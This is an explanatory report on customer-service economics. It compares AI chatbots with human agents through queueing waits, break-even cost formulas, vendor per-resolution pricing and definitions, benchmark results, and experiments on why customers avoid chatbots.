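# AI chatbots and human agents in customer service: costs, customer choice and staffing

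## Customer service channels and the measures used to compare them

Customer service is the help a firm gives to people who have bought something from it or are about to, such as when a parcel is late, a password has stopped working or a refund never came. Around the turn of the century, the telephone carried most of this work. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) cites an estimate of 1.55 million agents in American call centres in 1999. Web chat and social media came later, followed by AI chatbots, which are programs that converse with customers and try to resolve their requests. Each of these ways of reaching a firm is called a channel. This report compares the live-agent channel, in which a human worker deals with the customer in real time by phone or chat, with the chatbot channel.

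A firm can serve customers with chatbots, human agents or both. To choose, it needs to know how each channel affects customers' time and its own costs, and it needs measures of whether a channel works. Some common measures are quite misleading.

### One request, two routes

In the live-agent channel, a customer with a missing refund, for example, waits in line until an agent is free. The agent opens the order, finds that nobody recorded the returned parcel, and issues the refund. Usually the agent then only has to spend a minute or so writing up the case. Sometimes the agent can't resolve the problem and passes the customer to a more skilled colleague. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent contact with a firm, and their answers suggest that live agents pass on between 13% and 21% of the requests they handle.

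Customers don't have to wait in line for a chatbot. In the same survey, 77–79% of chatbot users said they had waited less than a minute, compared with 24–33% of people who went to a live agent. If the chatbot can't resolve the request, the customer then has to join the line for a human, having already spent time on the chatbot. This may happen because the problem is hard to describe or categorise, or because the firm has not authorised the chatbot to handle large sums.

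Kagan and colleagues therefore treat the chatbot as a gatekeeper, a first-stage worker (human or software) that resolves some requests and passes the rest to a more skilled and more expensive expert. A nurse who sees patients before the doctor is also a gatekeeper, but patients often have to go through the nurse, while many firms let customers skip the chatbot.

A handover can be a cold or a warm transfer. In a cold transfer, the first agent sends the customer to the expert's queue without any context, and the customer has to start again. In a warm transfer, the first agent stays, introduces the customer and explains the problem. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025) explain in *Customer Service Operations* that a warm transfer ties up the first agent until an expert is free, while a cold transfer takes more of the expert's time, because the expert has to work out what the first agent already knew.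 Customers in their survey preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait.

Their model allows a chatbot only cold transfers, which slightly understates what some current systems can do. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. When the chatbot can't help a customer, the customer moves to a human agent in the same chat window, and the agent can see the order history and earlier contacts in a side panel. The agent therefore starts with some information, although this is not a warm transfer because nobody introduces the customer.

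### From phone menus to software that issues refunds

Automated service is much older than the chatbot. Callers have used phone menus for decades, for example by pressing 1 for flight information. Gans and colleagues report that in many banks' call centres, these menus handled roughly 80% of calls from start to finish. Customers could even use them to move money between their accounts. But the menus could only follow paths programmed in advance, so a caller whose problem was not on the menu had to ask for a person.

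Early chatbots had much the same limit. Taobao's chatbot looked up the order and offered solutions from a fixed list. But *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Alibaba built in May 2024 that uses a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) to interpret each customer message, choose the next step and carry it out. The industry calls such software "agentic". By December 2026 it was available off the shelf. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business had added these abilities to its package for customer service departments.

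How much a chatbot resolves depends on the permissions a firm grants it as well as on how well it understands people. With the missing refund, a chatbot that can only read the account will tell the customer that the refund is pending, which the customer already knows, while one that can also write to the account can pay it. Alibaba started cautiously. In its August 2024 trial, it let the new system handle only standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats.

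### Two kinds of cost

A firm's wage bill for live agents rises with the number of customer requests, because each agent can serve only one customer at a time by phone, or perhaps a few by chat. A firm with twice the requests needs nearly twice the agents. *Queueing Models of Call Centers* (Koole and Mandelbaum, 2002) estimates that salaries make up 60–70% of a call centre's operating costs.

Most of a chatbot's costs come at the start. In November 2022, Dada and colleagues interviewed staff at BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs help desks for universities. Its clients paid for engineers to train the chatbot and for a little maintenance, but nothing per request. Once built, the chatbot could handle a virtually unlimited number of inquiries. Chatbots that run on large language models usually add a small charge for each use. BlackBeltHelp's engineers began with the most frequent questions and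 moved on to rarer ones, so each further improvement cost more and helped fewer people. A chatbot therefore costs least per inquiry when many customers ask the same few questions.

### Why waits rise steeply

How long customers wait for a human depends on how much work arrives and how many agents share it. Suppose a shop receives 120 requests an hour (the arrival rate) and each takes an agent five minutes, including the writing-up afterwards (the handling time). Then 600 minutes of work arrive every hour, enough to keep ten agents constantly busy, so the offered load is ten. Utilisation is the offered load divided by the number of agents on duty, so with twelve agents it is 83%.

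Ten agents would be too few, because requests arrive in bunches with gaps between them. Agents can't recover the working time lost in a gap, and with no slack to catch up after a bunch, the line keeps growing. The table gives the waits for larger teams, calculated with Erlang C, the standard formula for call centres, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that nobody hangs up. The average wait includes customers who don't wait at all.

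| Agents on duty | Utilisation | Customers who have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67% | 10% | 6 seconds |
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 13 seconds |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 29 seconds |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 67 seconds |
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 205 seconds |

Cutting staff from 15 agents to 14 adds seven seconds to the average wait, but cutting from 12 to 11 adds more than two minutes. The difference depends on how quickly a line clears once it has formed. When 120 customers arrive an hour, 15 busy agents can serve 180, so the line gets shorter by one customer a minute. Eleven busy agents can serve only 132, so the line gets shorter by one customer every five minutes, and another group of customers arrives long before it clears.

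At high utilisation, callers wait less in a big centre than in a small one, because random variations among many callers partly cancel out. In an example from Gans and colleagues, a centre receives 2,850 one-minute calls every half hour, enough to keep 95 agents fully busy, and has 100 agents on the phones. Utilisation is 95%, but the average wait under the Erlang C model is only about six seconds. Koole and Mandelbaum describe real centres, including a mail-order retailer with about 95 agents at 65% utilisation, where callers waited about one second. Twelve centres of a health insurer ran at 91%, with an average wait of 31 seconds, and 2.8% of callers gave up. Where agents work very close to 100% of the time, waits can reach many minutes. Size also matters when a centre adds a chatbot, because a chatbot that takes over part of the work leaves a smaller live team.

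Erlang C simplifies by assuming that customers never hang up. In practice some do, which shortens the line for everyone behind them, and some of them call again. Hang-ups also make the average waiting time look better, because the usual figure leaves out the people who gave up.

### Did the customer get the refund?

A short wait helps customers little if their problem remains unsolved. Koole and Mandelbaum warn that low waiting times can accompany hurried service and many repeat calls, so that the customer's total wait is long but spread over several attempts. Agents who hang up on customers would score very well on the usual measures of speed. Koole and Mandelbaum mention agents who did this in a centre whose bonus scheme may have rewarded the number of calls served.

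Firms want to know a chatbot's success rate, the probability that it resolves a request without a human. But they can most easily count containment, the fraction of chatbot conversations that end without reaching a human. Vendors' definitions tend to blur the two. Decagon's *Chatbot containment rate*, a glossary entry by a company that sells customer service AI, first describes contained conversations as "fully resolved" and then also counts any session that "ends without a transfer request". Under that rule, a customer who gives up in frustration and closes the window counts as contained.

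The retrial rate is a check on this. It is the fraction of customers who contact the firm again about the same problem within a set time. (Older call-centre research uses "retrial" more narrowly, for callers who never got through and try again.) Suppose 100 customers with missing refunds start with a chatbot, and the firm follows all of them for a week:

| How the conversation ended | Customers | Contacted the firm again within a week |
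|---|---|---|
| The chatbot resolved the request | 45 | 3 |
| The customer left, problem unsolved | 25 | 15 |
| The chatbot passed the customer to a human | 30 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 22 |

Containment is 70%, since 70 customers never reached a human. The success rate is 45%. The retrial rate is 22%, so a manager who counted everyone else as satisfied would get 78%. Ten of the 25 customers in the middle row neither got their refund nor came back, so neither containment nor the retrial rate counts them as failures. They may have disputed the charge with their bank or decided that the money wasn't worth more effort.

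A retrial also doesn't always mean that the first contact failed. The three customers in the top row may have come back only to ask when the money would arrive. A retrial rate also means little without its time window. Wang and colleagues count repeat contacts within seven days and find that 43% of Taobao chats led to one, while Ni and colleagues, studying the same platform, count only those within three days.

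A chapter on chatbot analytics from the publisher Manning notes that some transfers to a human agent are correct, just as some contained conversations fail. If a refund is larger than the chatbot may approve, the best it can do is transfer the customer quickly, but the request still counts against its success rate.

Firms ask customers to rate their support chats, but few do. In the Taobao trial, 17% of chats received a rating. Of the roughly 70,000 support conversations studied in *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), 5.55% did. Ratings also don't reliably show whether the problem was solved, since a customer can enjoy a quick, friendly chat and still have to come back about the same refund.

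### Replacing an agent and assisting one

In the cases described so far, the AI replaces the agent in the conversation, but it can also assist the agent. The two uses are easy to confuse because firms call both "AI in customer service". Alibaba has tested both on Taobao. In Ni and colleagues' trial, the customer talked to a human throughout, while the software diagnosed the problem and drafted a reply that the agent could send, change or ignore. In Wang and colleagues' trial, the software talked to the customer while a human supervisor watched. The supervisor could take over either on their own judgement or because a program had flagged the chat as likely to fail. Passing a conversation from the AI to a human in this way is called an escalation. Supervisors earned their piece rate for the chats they watched, whether or not they had to step in.

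AI can help human agents with routine tasks. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, advisers used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to send a customer a discount code, and now they type a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

In the shop with 120 requests an hour, an assistant shortens the handling time, while a replacement lowers the number of requests that reach agents. If an assistant cuts the handling time from five minutes to four, the offered load falls from ten to eight. If a chatbot resolves 24 of the 120 requests by itself, the load also falls to eight, but only if the other 96 still take five minutes each. They will probably take longer on average, because the chatbot will have resolved the easy ones. Gans and colleagues pointed out that when phone menus take calls out of the mix, the average length of the remaining calls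 changes.

Assistance does not change the customer's choice of channel, and a firm can add it to any live team. The larger decision is whether to offer live agents only, a chatbot only, or both. Some BlackBeltHelp clients wanted only live channels, others wanted a mixture, and at least one chose only the chatbot. In the model of Dada and colleagues, "chatbot only" describes just the front line, because requests the chatbot cannot resolve go to a human expert, whom the firm has to pay.

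## What a resolved request costs with a chatbot and with a human agent

When a chatbot fails, the firm pays for both the attempt and an agent. Trying the chatbot first therefore saves money only if it succeeds often enough that the savings on agents exceed the cost of all the chatbot attempts.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a request costs the firm h when it goes straight to an agent. A chatbot attempt costs b, whether or not it works. If it fails, the firm pays the agent's h after all, plus an extra cost f for the repeated explanation and the lost goodwill. If the chatbot succeeds with probability p, the average cost of trying it first is

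b + (1 − p)(h + f)

and this is less than h when

p > (b + f) / (h + f).

Suppose a chatbot attempt costs $0.50 and a failure costs an extra $1. If an agent costs $6 per request, the chatbot has to resolve more than 1.50/7, or 21%, of requests to save money. If an agent costs $2, it has to resolve more than 1.50/3, or 50%. A firm with cheap offshore labour therefore needs a chatbot that resolves a much larger share of requests. A chatbot that resolves 40% saves $1.30 per request when agents cost $6, but adds $0.30 per request when they cost $2.

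The formula includes the cost of the chatbot's failures, which a simple comparison of cost per resolution leaves out. A chatbot that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time costs $1.67 per resolution, less than an agent at $2. But the other 70% of customers go on to an agent and cost another $3 each, so the average request costs $2.60, more than with an agent alone.

The hardest number to estimate is f, the extra cost when the chatbot fails, because a firm can time the agent's extra minutes but can only guess at the value of the lost goodwill. If f were zero, the chatbot would have to resolve 8% of requests to break even against the $6 agent and 25% against the $2 agent. If f were $3, it would have to resolve 39% and 70%. Firms can lower f somewhat, for example by showing the agent the customer's history, as Taobao does.

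The formula also ignores differences in what requests cost to handle. A chatbot saves the agent's cost only on the requests it resolves, which tend to be the easy ones, so h should be the agent's cost on those requests. If the average request costs $6 with an agent but the easy ones cost only $3, the break-even success rate rises from 21% to 38%.

Many vendors now charge a price v for each success and nothing for a failure. The average cost is then pv + (1 − p)(h + f), and the chatbot is cheaper when

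p > f / (h + f − v),

as long as v is below h. If a success costs as much as an agent, no success rate is high enough. If f were zero, any success rate at all would save money, because the firm would lose nothing on a failure. But the vendor doesn't compensate the firm for an annoyed customer, so some bar remains. With v and f both at $1, it is 17% against the $6 agent and 50% against the $2 agent.

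A firm that builds its own chatbot has to recover the development cost as well. The BlackBeltHelp clients that Dada and colleagues describe paid for little else. If development costs F a year and the chatbot receives N requests, each attempt in effect costs F/N more:

p > (b + F/N + f) / (h + f).

Suppose the development cost F is $60,000 and an agent costs $6 per request. With 120,000 requests a year, development adds $0.50 to each attempt, and the share of requests the chatbot must resolve to break even rises from 21% to 29%. With 20,000 requests, development adds $3 and the share is 64%. With 10,000 requests, the share is over 100%, so even a chatbot that resolved every request would lose money.

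If a human agent costs $2 per request, a chatbot that succeeds half the time only breaks even before development costs, so no number of requests would pay for building it.

### What an agent costs

An agent's wage is only part of h. The firm also pays for benefits, holidays, training, supervisors, desks and software, and the total is called the loaded cost. The firm pays for the minutes between customers too, so the cost of a request is the loaded cost per hour times the handling time in hours, divided by utilisation. At 83% utilisation, a ten-minute request takes up twelve minutes of paid time, which costs $6 at a loaded cost of $30 an hour and $2 at $10 an hour.

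Those hourly costs are round assumptions of $30 for an agent in the United States and $10 for one in India or the Philippines. Actual costs vary with language, skill and whether the firm employs the agents or outsources the work. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, provides a rough check on the $10 figure by treating $3 per resolution as more than many offshore agents who serve consumers would cost.

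Handling time matters as much as the wage. If a request takes five minutes, as in the shop with 120 requests an hour, the same agents cost $3 and $1 per request, and the chatbot's break-even resolution rate rises to 38% and 75%. A chatbot saves the most on requests that take a person a long time but are easy for software, such as L'Oréal's discount-code requests.

When a chatbot handles a request, the firm saves money only if it schedules fewer agent hours or gives the agents other useful work, because it still pays agents for idle time.

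### What vendors charge

Salesforce, one of the largest sellers of software for managing customers, has tried several ways of charging. *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation, $2 per resolution for a ready-made chatbot called Help Agent, and credits at $500 per 100,000. Firms use credits to pay for each action the chatbot takes, such as looking up an order, at $0.10 per action in text and $0.15 by voice. In Salesforce's example, when a customer asks where an order is, the chatbot identifies the customer and retrieves the order, and these two actions cost $0.20. A phone call to change a reservation takes four voice actions and costs $0.60. Data services can cost extra.

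Fin, a chatbot from the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per "outcome", Sher writes in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. An outcome is usually a resolution, but it can also be a handover to a human that the firm programmed into the chatbot. In that case the firm pays for both the chatbot and the agent. Fin doesn't charge for a handover when the customer asks for a human. Firms that use Fin with another company's help-desk software must pay for a minimum number of resolutions, so part of their cost is fixed.

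Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, lists automated resolutions at $1.50 each on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It is moving its customers to a scheme with several tiers of resolution. It doesn't publish the prices of the tiers and negotiates them with new customers during the changeover.

The table applies the formulas to these prices, with f at $1.

| What the firm pays for the chatbot | Break-even against a $6 agent | Break-even against a $2 agent |
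|---|---|---|
| $0.20 per attempt (Salesforce credits, two actions) | 17% | 40% |
| $2 per conversation (Salesforce) | 43% | never cheaper |
| $0.99 per resolution (Fin) | 17% | 50% |
| $1.50 per resolution (Zendesk on AWS) | 18% | 67% |
| $2 per resolution (Salesforce Help Agent) | 20% | never cheaper |
| $3 per resolution (Gartner's forecast for 2030) | 25% | never cheaper |

Tripling the chatbot's price per resolution from $0.99 to $3 raises the break-even threshold by only eight percentage points when the chatbot is compared with the $6 agent. When it is compared with the $2 agent, that price determines whether the chatbot saves money.

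For simple requests, paying Salesforce by credits costs far less than paying its price of $2 per resolution. If the chatbot finds seven orders out of ten, the credits cost $0.29 per order found. For longer requests, credits can cost more. At a 50% success rate, the two options cost the same when each attempt takes ten text actions, and paying per resolution is cheaper when attempts take more.

### Whether AI will stay this cheap

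Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution. It says data centres are getting more expensive and AI vendors will have to stop subsidising their growth and turn a profit. It also expects firms to give chatbots more complicated requests, which use more computing and need expensive staff to set up. Patrick Quinlan, a Gartner analyst, expects full automation to be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations".

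The computing can currently be very cheap. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ranks models on difficult banking requests in its *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* and gives the cost per task. That cost rounds to $0.00 for the three cheapest models, though none of them is among the three best. So the forecast depends mostly on vendors' margins, how much harder the requests become, and everything a firm needs besides the model. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists some of these other needs, including governance controls and the systems that search a firm's documents for the chatbot.

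Even if Gartner is right, a chatbot at $3 per resolution would cost less than the $6 agent at any success rate above 25%. The firms with reason to worry are those that already have cheap offshore agents, because today's chatbot price is close to the point where switching would no longer save them money.

### When a customer who gave up counts as a success

A price per resolution is useful only if the definition of a resolution is sound. No vendor can check whether a refund reached the customer's bank account, for example, so each has rules for guessing from the conversation whether the request was resolved.

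Fin counts a request as resolved if it gave an answer and the customer asked for no further help. A reply such as "OK thanks" makes it a confirmed resolution. If the customer leaves without replying, it is an "assumed resolution", and the firm pays the same $0.99. According to Sher's page, this includes customers who leave frustrated, unless the software notices the frustration and passes them to a human. A firm can also set Fin to ask for information before it hands a customer over. If the customer asks for a person, is asked for this information and then doesn't answer, Fin still records a resolution and charges for it.

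Salesforce's rule for Help Agent is similar. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin asked Prasad Raje, the executive in charge of the product, for the exact definition. The customer and the chatbot must have exchanged at least two turns of messages, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The conversation must also end without a handover to a human, unless the last feedback is explicitly positive. Silence counts as a resolution after two hours by message or ten minutes by phone. Martin asked what happens if someone closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

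Zendesk has become stricter about what it bills for. Its *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes the older rules, under which an automatic email reply could count as a resolution if the customer clicked on a suggested help article and nobody wrote again for 72 hours. Under the tiers of May 2026, Zendesk waits 72 hours and then uses a language model to check whether the chatbot solved the problem. If the check finds that it did, Zendesk charges for a "verified resolution". Otherwise, the conversation is a "contained resolution" and is free. This is better than treating silence as a resolution because the check can detect when a chatbot merely repeated that a refund was pending, though it still can't confirm that a promised refund was ever paid.

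Zendesk changed the rate on its dashboard in the opposite direction. The rate used to include only verified resolutions. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) says that the rate now also includes contained ones and warns customers that it may rise. In the earlier example of 100 customers with missing refunds, the chatbot helped 45, lost 25 and passed 30 to a human. If the model sorted them all correctly, the dashboard would have shown 45% under the old formula and would show 70% for the same service under the new one.

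With agents only, the same 100 customers would cost $600, at $6 each. With the chatbot, they cost at least $365, made up of $50 for the attempts, $210 for the 30 failures at $7 each, and $105 for the 15 of the 25 lost customers who came back within the week, also at $7 each. The saving is therefore at most $235, and it is smaller if any of the few customers who returned from the other two groups took up agent time. A manager who counted all 70 contained conversations as successes would leave out the $105 and put the saving at $340.

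The ten who never came back used no agent time, so in the accounts they look like the chatbot's cheapest successes. If the shop loses $23.50 of future profit to a competitor on each of them, the whole saving is gone.

False resolutions also raise what a company pays the vendor per real resolution. If Fin charged for all 70, the bill would be $69.30 for 45 real resolutions, or $1.54 each. Intercom cancels the charge when a customer returns to the same conversation, so if all 15 did that, the price would fall to $1.21. The rule doesn't cover customers who phone instead. At Salesforce's price of $2, a bill for all 70 would come to $3.11 per real resolution, already more than Gartner's forecast for 2030.

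Raje argues that paying by result aligns Salesforce's incentives with its clients' goals, but it does so only in part. A vendor that earns nothing when a customer reaches a human gains from making humans hard to find. Under these definitions, a customer who gives up looking can bring in the same fee as one who got help.

### Success rates in use

Vendors report that their chatbots resolve around two thirds of requests on average. Intercom reports 67% for Fin, across more than 7,000 teams, and Salesforce (2026) reports that its chatbot resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on the company's own help site. Pinecone, a database company, reports lower rates in *The ceiling was never the model*. Its support chatbot resolved 24.6% of tickets alone, which rose to 55.1% after the company connected it to Nexus, a product it sells for organising documents so that AI can use them. If that is typical,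 the state of a firm's documents matters at least as much as the choice of model, though Pinecone has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

All three companies are measuring products they sell, and Intercom's 67% includes the assumed resolutions. The true rate must be lower, by an amount that nobody outside the company can know. Suppose Fin charges for 67 of every 100 requests, but some of those resolutions are false because the customer gave up and later cost the firm the price of an agent plus $1. The chatbot stays cheaper than a $6 agent even if 43 of the 67 are false, but 12 false ones wipe out the saving over a $2 agent.

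An American firm with American agents can therefore use a loose definition of success when comparing costs, but a firm with offshore agents needs to know its true success rate fairly precisely. It could estimate that rate by asking a random sample of customers after their chats whether their problem was solved. If 400 answered, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, provided that they were typical of the rest.

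An average also hides large differences between types of request, and vendors' headline figures don't separate them. The nearest thing to an outside measurement is *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven AI models on 120 tasks in six regulated fields. One of the researchers works for Genesys, which sells call-centre software and helped pay for the work, but the models came from other companies. In each task, the model talked to a customer played by another AI model and used software tools to do things like file a dispute or change a record. The researchers checked whether the records showed the right result and, separately, whether the model had followed the required steps. For example, when a customer reports a dispute by phone and the bank wants written confirmation, American rules require the bank to tell the customer so and give the address to send it to. A model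 that files the dispute correctly but leaves this out passes only the first check.

| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and right process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94% | 6% |
| Government benefits | 84% | 4% |
| Healthcare | 14% | 2% |
| All six fields | 69% | 14% |

The right-outcome rates of the seven models ranged only from 62% to 78%, so the type of request made far more difference than the model. This suggests that a firm should apply the break-even formula to each type separately. Suppose half of a firm's requests are of a type the chatbot resolves 90% of the time, and the other half are of a type it resolves 15% of the time. If an agent costs $2 per request, sending everything to the chatbot first costs $1.93 per request, which is barely less than using agents alone. Sending only the first type to the chatbot, and the rest straight to agents, costs $1.40. To do this, the firm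 needs a way to tell the types apart at the start, such as a menu.

The 14% in the last column is alarming, but a single lapse, however minor, fails the whole run. Yu and colleagues graded the runs with an AI model combined with some fixed checks. On 120 test conversations, a human expert agreed with 95% of the fail verdicts but only 70% of the pass verdicts. The seven models tested didn't include the strongest ones of late 2026. The study also didn't test human agents, so it doesn't show how many of the required steps they would skip.

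Skipped steps can cost money even when the outcome is right. About 80% of the runs with the right outcome had a process failure. If each failure cost the firm an average of $1 in complaints and penalties, each success would cost $0.80 more on average. For a firm that pays Fin's $0.99, the break-even success rate would rise from 17% to 19% against the $6 agent, and from 50% to 83% against the $2 agent.

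### What the benchmarks test

The best-known test of customer service chatbots is tau-bench, which AI developers use to compare models. A simulated customer has a goal, such as changing a flight, and the model has to achieve it by talking to the customer, using the company's database and following a written policy. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the model passes if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the model's messages contain all the information the task asks for. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A later version adds technical support for mobile phones, where the model also has to talk customers through steps on their own phones.

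Strong models now pass most of these tasks. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated the benchmark into Japanese, replaced American names and addresses with Japanese ones, and ran 18 models on it three times each. These are four of them:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| GLM-5.2 (free to download) | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
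| Qwen3.5-4B (small, free to download) | 24.0% | 6.7% | 33.6% |

While translating tau-bench, the researchers found two faults in it. First, about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't say which of several payment cards to use, so the model had to guess which one was in the answer key. Second, when a model repeatedly gave an empty or garbled reply, tau-bench dropped that attempt from the average instead of counting it as a failure. The small Qwen model scored 93.3% on the English airline tasks under that rule, and 28.7% after the rule was corrected. A firm that picked a cheap model from the published scores could have ended up paying far more than it expected, because a real customer who gets an empty reply will want a human agent.

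The simulated customers cause errors too. *Lost in Simulation* argues that they are unreliable stand-ins for real people. In the Japanese results, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of its 342 retail attempts. Yano and colleagues used another model to sort the failures by cause, and it attributed 36 to the simulated customer, 23 to the chatbot and four to the test itself. By that count, the chatbot was at fault in 7% of attempts. Real customers can also be confused or forget to mention something, and a chatbot has to cope with them.

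A harder test, tau-Banking, is closer to the work of a bank's help desk. The model gets roughly 700 documents about the bank's products and procedures and has to find the right ones before it can act. Barres, one of the test's creators, reports in *news* that the best score was 25.5% in March 2026 and 37.4% in May. Qwen3.8 Max now has the best score on Artificial Analysis's list, 51.3%. The best score has doubled since March, but the best model still fails about half the tasks, which is the break-even point when an attempt costs $0.50 and a human agent costs $2.

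On the phone, models also have to understand speech. *𝜏-voice*, from Sierra, which sells customer service AI, uses 278 of the same tasks but adds street noise, different accents, interruptions and poor phone audio. The best voice model passed 30% of the tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, when the best text models passed about 85%. Sierra treats the numbers as indicative because the accents are computer-generated and all the calls are in English.

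None of these scores can be used directly as p in the formula, because the benchmarks give the model every tool it needs and the simulated customer is usually willing to continue for as long as the task takes. A real firm's chatbot may have fewer permissions and a different mix of requests, and some customers ask for a human before it tries to resolve the request.

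## How customers choose between a chatbot and a live agent

Many firms let customers choose between a chatbot and a live agent, and even a good chatbot saves little if few people use it. Standard queueing models assume that customers pick whichever channel takes less time on average. Kagan and colleagues tested this assumption in paid experiments and found that people chose the chatbot less often than the models predict, mostly because they disliked a channel that might fail and pass them on to a live agent.

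### The channel with the shorter expected time

Suppose a customer with a missing refund can wait W minutes in line and then spend S minutes with an agent. The alternative is a chatbot that takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the customer has to join the line after all. The expected time with the chatbot is

t + (1 − p)(W + S)

and this is less than W + S when

p > t / (W + S).

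This is the firm's break-even formula with minutes in place of dollars and no extra cost for a failure.

Suppose customers wait three minutes for an agent, who then takes five minutes to handle the request. The chatbot takes three minutes, and customers whose requests it fails to resolve must then wait for an agent. Trying the chatbot first saves time on average if it resolves more than 37.5% of such requests. At a success rate of 45%, it takes an average of 7.4 minutes, compared with eight for going straight to an agent. If the wait is only one minute, the chatbot has to resolve more than 50% to save time. At 45%, trying it first takes an average of 6.3 minutes, compared with six for the agent. At that success rate, the same customer would therefore save time on average by choosing the chatbot when the line is long and the agent when it is short.

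The 7.4 minutes is an average. With the three-minute line, 45% of chatbot users finish in three minutes and the other 55% need eleven. A customer with a meeting in ten minutes would be wise to choose the agent, which takes eight minutes.

Customers also rarely know these numbers. Kagan and colleagues ran a survey before their experiments, and fewer than a third of respondents had received any estimate of the waits.

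### What people remembered of earlier chatbots

Kagan and colleagues surveyed 198 people in June 2022 and 202 in July 2023, asking each about a contact in the previous twelve months. The chatbots they described are now old, and few can have run on large language models. People recalled that the chatbot had resolved their request in 34% of cases in the first wave and 42% in the second, compared with 79% and 87% for live agents. One person complained that the chatbot had offered four or five options, none of which fitted.

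When a chatbot failed, customers often faced more than another wait. In the second wave, 27% of chatbot users moved on to another agent, 14% had to call a different number, and 17% never got their problem solved.

With success rates like these, avoiding the chatbot was often faster. If a chatbot resolves 40% of requests and takes three minutes, it saves time on average only when waiting for an agent and talking to one would take more than seven and a half minutes. At the 67% resolution rate that Intercom reports for Fin, which is probably too high, the threshold falls to four and a half minutes. So customers who still judge chatbots by the ones they used in 2022 will avoid some that would now save them time.

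Respondents in the second wave also said which channel they generally prefer and why. About 70% preferred live agents, and most of them said this was because agents can handle more complicated requests. Only 16% of all respondents preferred agents because they like dealing with a human. The other 30% or so preferred chatbots, mostly for their speed.

### Thirty-three choices with real waits

Kagan and colleagues tested whether people avoid chatbots because they are slow or avoid them even when they are faster. They recruited Americans online and asked each to choose 33 times between two channels. In one, participants waited in line for an agent, who always resolved the request. In the other, a chatbot answered at once but could fail, and participants then had to wait in line for an agent. Participants knew how long each stage would take and how often the chatbot succeeded.

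Participants watched a progress bar fill and pressed keys when prompted, rather than making a real service request. The researchers drew three of each participant's 33 choices at random, and the participant had to sit through the waits for those choices before collecting a fixed payment, so choosing a slow channel took up more of their time.

In the short version, the agent channel always took 40 seconds, including 20 seconds in line. The choices came in three lists of eleven, each of which made the chatbot gradually more attractive. One list raised the chatbot's success rate from 25% to 75%, another cut the time it took from 30 seconds to 10, and the third cut the wait after a failure from 40 seconds to zero. For example, with a success rate of 60% and 20 seconds for every stage, the chatbot channel took 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 36 seconds on average, four fewer than the agent channel. The long version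 doubled all the times.

In every list of eleven choices, the agent was faster on average in the first five, the two channels tied in the sixth, and the chatbot was faster in the last five. Someone who cared only about expected time, and picked at random when the channels tied, would choose the chatbot 5.5 times on average.

People who choose the chatbot less often may dislike being passed from one stage to another (transfer aversion) or not knowing how long the whole process will take (risk aversion). Kagan and colleagues call these two together gatekeeper aversion. People may also dislike software itself (algorithm aversion). To separate these motives, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the task. Of the participants, 597 passed all the checks.

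| Version | Names of the channels | Second stage | Motives that could play a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | None | Always happens | Transfer aversion |
| Uncertain | None | Happens if the first stage fails | Transfer and risk aversion |
| Labelled | "Live Agent" and "Chatbot" | Happens if the first stage fails | All three |

In the version where outcomes were certain, one of the choices was between two options. The first was 20 seconds in line followed by 20 seconds of service. The second was 10 seconds of service, then 10 seconds in line, then 20 more seconds of service. Both take 40 seconds and neither involves risk, so the only reason to prefer the first is that it has fewer interruptions.

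### What kept people away from the chatbot

Interruptions alone put some people off. In the certain version, participants chose the two-stage channel an average of 4.47 times out of eleven when the times were short and 4.32 times when they were long, compared with the 5.5 expected if they cared only about total time. Nobody had mentioned a chatbot, so these figures don't reflect dislike of chatbots. The effect is fairly small. Neighbouring choices in the short version differ by two seconds, so choosing the two-stage channel about one time fewer means that the average participant would accept about two extra seconds, on a total of 40, to avoid a second stage. In the long version, it was about five seconds on 80.

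Uncertainty made people avoid the two-stage channel considerably more. Across all versions, when that channel was faster, the share of people who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than predicted. Doubling the times lowered its use by another 4.4 points on average.

Calling the channel a chatbot lowered uptake by at most another ten points. Kagan and colleagues detected no effect of the label when times were short, but they did detect a drop when times were long. If the label made no difference, chance would produce a drop at least that large 4.6% of the time, barely under the usual limit of 5%. A researcher who hadn't predicted a drop would also count rises, which doubles the figure to about 9%. The evidence for algorithm aversion in this experiment is therefore much weaker than the evidence for gatekeeper aversion.

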